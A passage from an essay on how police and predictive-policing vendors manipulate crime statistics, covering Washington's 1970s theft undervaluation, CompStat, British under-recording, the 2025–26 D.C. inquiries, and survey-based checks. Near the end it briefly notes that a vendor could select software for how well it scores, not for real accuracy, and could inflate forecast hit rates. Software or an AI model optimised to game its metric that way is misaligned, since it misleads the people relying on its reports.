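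He also writes that the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures. One of his sources is a 1972 study of Washington, D.C. The published version, *Getting the Crime Rate Down* by Seidman and Couzens (1974), more cautiously attributes "at least part" of the fall in Washington's recorded crime to the way police classified thefts and, to a lesser extent, burglaries.

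### Thefts worth $49

At the time, the FBI's main crime index counted a theft only if the property was worth at least $50. Police officers set the value, usually without seeing the property, so they could keep a theft out of the index by valuing it at $49. A reporter, Patrick Collins, found cases in which officers had valued the property at about $49 and an insurer had paid the victim several hundred dollars more.

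Jerry Wilson became Washington's police chief in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. Index crimes fell from 62,229 in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970. Thefts of $50 or more fell by 2,094, accounting for 72% of the decline.

Seidman and Couzens reasoned that large and small thefts should normally rise and fall together. In the two years before Wilson's appointment, the monthly number of large thefts explained about 81% of the variation in the number of small ones. Afterwards it explained about 9%. The statistical test is less conclusive than it looks because the errors were correlated from month to month, but the change is easy to see on a graph. The police replied that they had started to count petty thefts they used to list in a separate complaint book. But when Seidman and Couzens removed thefts of less than $5 from the data, the pattern hardly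 changed.

An accounting firm later checked 440 thefts that police had valued at between $35 and $65. It found 74 errors, of which 64 made the theft look less serious and nine made it look more serious.

| Year ending in June | Valued below $50 by police | Below $50 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 41% | 32% |
| 1971 | 54% | 48% |
| 1972 | 64% | 43% |

The audit confirms that police often undervalued stolen property under Wilson. It can't show that the practice began with him, since it covered almost none of the period before his appointment. The FBI dropped the $50 threshold in 1973, which removed both the reason to undervalue property and the method for detecting undervaluation.

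When police start recording crime more honestly, the crime figures can rise even if crime itself does not. In the early 1950s, a new police commissioner in Philadelphia found that officers had faked records for years. He set up a central reporting system, and recorded major crimes rose from 16,773 in 1951 to 28,560 in 1953. If the city had judged him by the change in recorded crime, it would have concluded that he had done a terrible job.

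### CompStat and the British inquiries

In the 1990s, New York's police department introduced CompStat, a management system in which precinct commanders have to answer for crime trends at regular meetings. In 2008, the criminologists John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired officers of the rank of captain and above about the system. More than a hundred said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports. Some described colleagues searching eBay for lower prices for stolen goods, so that a theft would fall below the $1,000 threshold for a felony.

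In a later survey of nearly 2,000 retirees of all ranks, those who had left most recently reported more pressure both to keep down the figures for serious crime and to make stops. Retirees who choose to answer an anonymous survey may be more critical of their old employer than most, and the survey doesn't measure how many reports were false. Still, the two pressures distort different records. A forecasting program that used felony reports from such a department would have data on too few incidents, while one that used stops or minor arrests would have data on extra ones that officers had made to satisfy their superiors.

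In England and Wales, the police inspectorate estimated in 2014 that police failed to record 19% of the crimes the public reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences. That year, a parliamentary committee blamed numerical targets for encouraging officers to misrecord crime, and the national statistics regulator withdrew its quality mark from the police figures. The inspectorate also found poor training and weak supervision, so targets don't explain all the missing crimes.

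### Washington again

In August 2025, President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington and placed its police department under temporary federal control. A congressional committee and the local US Attorney's office investigated whether the department had manipulated its crime figures.

In *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff accuse Washington, D.C.'s police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders to keep offences out of a public daily report that covers nine types of felony. One commander described a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander had reported it as assault with a dangerous weapon, which appears in the daily report, but a superior passed down an instruction to call it endangerment with a firearm, which does not.

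The committee's Democratic staff drew the opposite conclusion from the same eight interviews. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) quotes commanders who denied being under pressure to downgrade offences and considered the daily figures accurate. It also cites a leaked draft from the US Attorney's office that identified only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm. None of the six should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon, although ten cases of aggravated assault should have been.

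The US Attorney's office found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports in ways that made crime look lower, according to AP's *DC’s inspector general is investigating police crime statistics* (2026). Neither investigation found grounds for criminal charges. Smith, who has since resigned, denies that anyone manipulated the figures during her tenure. After an internal inquiry, the department put 13 officers on leave and told them they might lose their jobs. *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe* (Lybrand, 2026) reports that the interim chief would not say what the inquiry had found and that some of the 13 were already on leave for other reasons. By late July, two had left the department, according to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026).

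The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) finds that the department mostly would not have noticed false figures. The department had disbanded its independent unit for checking crime reports in about 2013 and never replaced it. The inspectors did not test whether particular reports were accurate, so their findings neither confirm nor refute the accusations against Smith.

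My reading would be too strong if it made either staff report the whole truth, since both had obvious political uses.

The homicide figures suggest that at least some of the fall in crime was real, although a department can also exaggerate a real fall. Washington had 127 homicides in 2025, 32% fewer than the year before, and a killing is much harder to reclassify than an assault.

### Reasons to want more crime on the books

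Nearly all of this manipulation lowers recorded crime, whereas a system scored on its hits would gain from more recorded crime. But police also have reasons to want higher figures. One Washington commander, quoted in both staff reports, described pressure in both directions. When the Republicans asked about the leadership's priorities, the commander answered that the goal was to have the lowest crime possible to report to the mayor. The Democrats quote the same commander as saying that hiding crime would lead the chief to move resources to another district.

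High crime can bring a police department more money as well as more officers. In Washington, index crimes rose by 26% between 1968 and 1969, and Congress authorised a police force that grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 by September 1970. Seidman and Couzens note that some places used crime figures to allocate funds, and that there is sometimes pressure to increase the number of crimes. However, a chief may lose the job over a rise that helps the department's budget. Wilson, Washington's police chief, said publicly that he would probably be replaced if crime did not fall. A chief who wanted a larger budget could also get higher figures by recording minor incidents more thoroughly, without letting more crime happen.

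Quotas reward officers for finding offences, but only up to the quota. Suppose an officer has to make ten arrests a month for minor offences and comes across thirty such offences. If patrols deter half of them, the officer can still make ten arrests. Deterrence becomes a problem for the officer only when fewer than ten offences are left, and even then the officer can arrest people for things that most officers would overlook. A quota for stops gives officers even less reason to want crime, because stopping an innocent person counts as much as stopping a burglar.

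Asset forfeiture comes closer to rewarding crime itself. American police can seize property they suspect is connected to a crime, often without convicting the owner, and in many states they keep some or all of the proceeds. *Policing for Profit*, a 1998 article by Eric Blumenson and Eva Nilsen, recounts what former New York police commissioner Patrick Murphy told Congress about Interstate 95. Cash to buy drugs went south, and the drugs came north. Police had a financial reason to put roadblocks on the southbound side, because they could keep the cash but had to destroy the drugs. A department that did this would let drugs through, and its income would depend on the trade continuing.

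The Border Patrol has predictive units that use financial data to pick out drivers. If these units were judged by the value of what officers seized, they would do better by choosing drivers with cash than by choosing those whose arrest would most reduce smuggling. It is unclear whether they are judged this way.

### What a vendor has to show

A software vendor needs customers to renew their contracts, and renewals may depend little on accurate forecasts. In its 2023 test of Geolitica, the company formerly called PredPol, The Markup counted a forecast for Plainfield as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted area during the shift. Fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts were correct, or under 0.5%, a rate that a vendor is unlikely to advertise. This doesn't prove that the software was worse than an analyst or a random choice of areas, because few city blocks have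 a burglary on any given day.

Plainfield's police captain told The Markup that the department hardly used the software and had dropped it for that reason. Better forecasts would probably not have changed that decision. The vendor must have had little incentive there to make its predictions come true, since nobody at the department seems to have been checking them.

A vendor whose customers did check would have easier ways to look accurate than bringing about crime. Suppose a box has a 0.4% chance of a crime in each 12-hour shift. Over 90 days, or 180 shifts, the chance of at least one crime is

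1 − 0.996¹⁸⁰ ≈ 51%

The vendor could raise its success rate from 0.4% to 51% by forecasting for three months instead of one shift, although the forecast would be much less useful to a patrol officer. It could also draw larger boxes or include more types of crime.

Vendors more often advertise falling crime, so they have a reason to want low crime figures, as the police chief does, and a high baseline to compare them with. Their incentives regarding crime itself are mixed, because fear of crime helps sell the product, as it does locks and alarms, but a rise in a customer's crime figures is bad advertising. Vendors also can't send out patrols, so they could raise crime only through the maps and advice they give the police, and would gain most if the police didn't notice.

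### How a forecast changes the pressure

Police can use a forecast to justify a patrol that an officer or commander already wanted. If a resident asks why police keep stopping people on one street, "the computer flagged it" sounds more neutral than "we think there are criminals here", even when the computer flagged the street because of earlier stops. Police can also act on a forecast without mentioning it, so the people they stop have no reason to ask about it. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that a Border Patrol algorithm flagged cars by their routes, and that local officers then stopped the drivers for minor traffic violations.

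A department could also use forecasts to set new targets for officers, such as a quota of minutes in each forecast box, measured with a log of patrol times like the one officers kept in the Los Angeles trials. Officers could then meet the quota by parking in the box, whether or not they deterred anyone, and a supervisor's map would show every box as fully patrolled.

If crime rises despite the forecasts, the police and the vendor can blame each other. A commander can say that officers followed the map, and the vendor can reply that they did not follow it properly. Both excuses may be true, and poor use by the police may explain why Chicago's list did not prevent crime.

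False records can also change actual crime by changing where forecasts send patrols. Suppose a patrol map has room for one more box, and the first candidate has ten recorded assaults while the second has eight. A commander who wants better figures has three of the ten reclassified as an offence that the program doesn't count, leaving seven, so the patrol goes to the second box. Total crime would then rise if patrols prevented more crime in the first box than in the second. The commander wouldn't gain from that rise, which would be a side effect of an incentive to make crime look lower.

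### Institutions or machines

There is a good case that asking about the incentives of software distracts from the institutional pressures on police. Wilson's officers needed only a pen to turn a serious theft into a minor one, and none of the manipulation alleged in New York, Britain or Washington required a forecast. The pressure came from chiefs, politicians and targets. The remedies are also institutional, and Washington's inspector general recommended an independent unit to review crime reports, tighter control over who can edit them, up-to-date policies and regular audits.

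Automation could strengthen the pressure to lower crime figures. A chief who wants lower figures has to persuade many officers to go along, and some will refuse or later testify about it, as a few of Washington's commanders did. A vendor that keeps whichever version of its software scores best doesn't have to ask anyone to do anything wrong, and it can install that version in dozens of cities at once. Christiano's worry about optimising what is easy to measure also applies here.

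Automation can make manipulation harder for some people to detect and easier for others. Washington's records system, Mark43, let authorised users change the classification of an approved report without notifying the officer who wrote it. But it also logged who made each change, which is better evidence than anyone had about the $49 thefts. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that no unit in the police department was responsible for routinely reviewing those logs.

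The institutional view therefore seems right that most of the pressure starts with people, who choose the score. A department that rewards low crime figures will probably prefer software that helps produce them. The view is less convincing as a reason to ignore the software, because an investigation that looks only for an order, or for an officer who altered a report, would miss a patrol map that a vendor chose for its score without knowing why it scored well.

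### Measures that police don't control

A victim survey asks a random sample of people whether anyone has committed a crime against them, and whether they told the police. It can count crimes that the police never recorded, and officers can't improve its results by reclassifying reports. Early American surveys suggested that victims didn't report about a third of robberies and two thirds of burglaries. In England and Wales, crime fell faster in police figures than in the national survey in the years before the 2014 inquiries, which was one sign of a problem with how police recorded crime.

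Victim surveys leave out murder because the victims can't be interviewed, and they usually miss drug sales and crimes against businesses. Respondents also forget incidents or misdate them. Survey results, too, can be distorted if people's jobs depend on them, so a police department probably shouldn't run the survey used to judge whether its software worked.

Other sources can fill some of the gaps in police records. Hospitals count gunshot wounds regardless of what police record, and insurers have their own reasons to value stolen property carefully. Gunshot sensors don't rely on officers' reports, but they aren't always independent of the predictive software vendor, since the maker of ShotSpotter took over Geolitica's customers. Emergency calls can reveal incidents that people reported but police did not record. In August 2025, a Washington police supervisor mistakenly had three separate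 burglaries entered under one number, and the error was discovered only because a dispatcher asked about it. The inspector general recommended regularly comparing calls with crime reports, but the department has not agreed, saying that operators are not trained to classify crimes.

The main difficulty with surveys is their size. Suppose 2% of a city's households suffer a burglary each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise from one year to the next, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the city would need to survey about

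(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.001² ≈ 307,000

households each year. Many cities don't have that many. A survey of 5,000 households would find about 100 victims and could reveal a large gap between crime and the police figures, such as the one in Britain. It could not detect the few extra burglaries that a slightly worse patrol map might cause, least of all in a single flagged box, where there may be only a few dozen households to ask.
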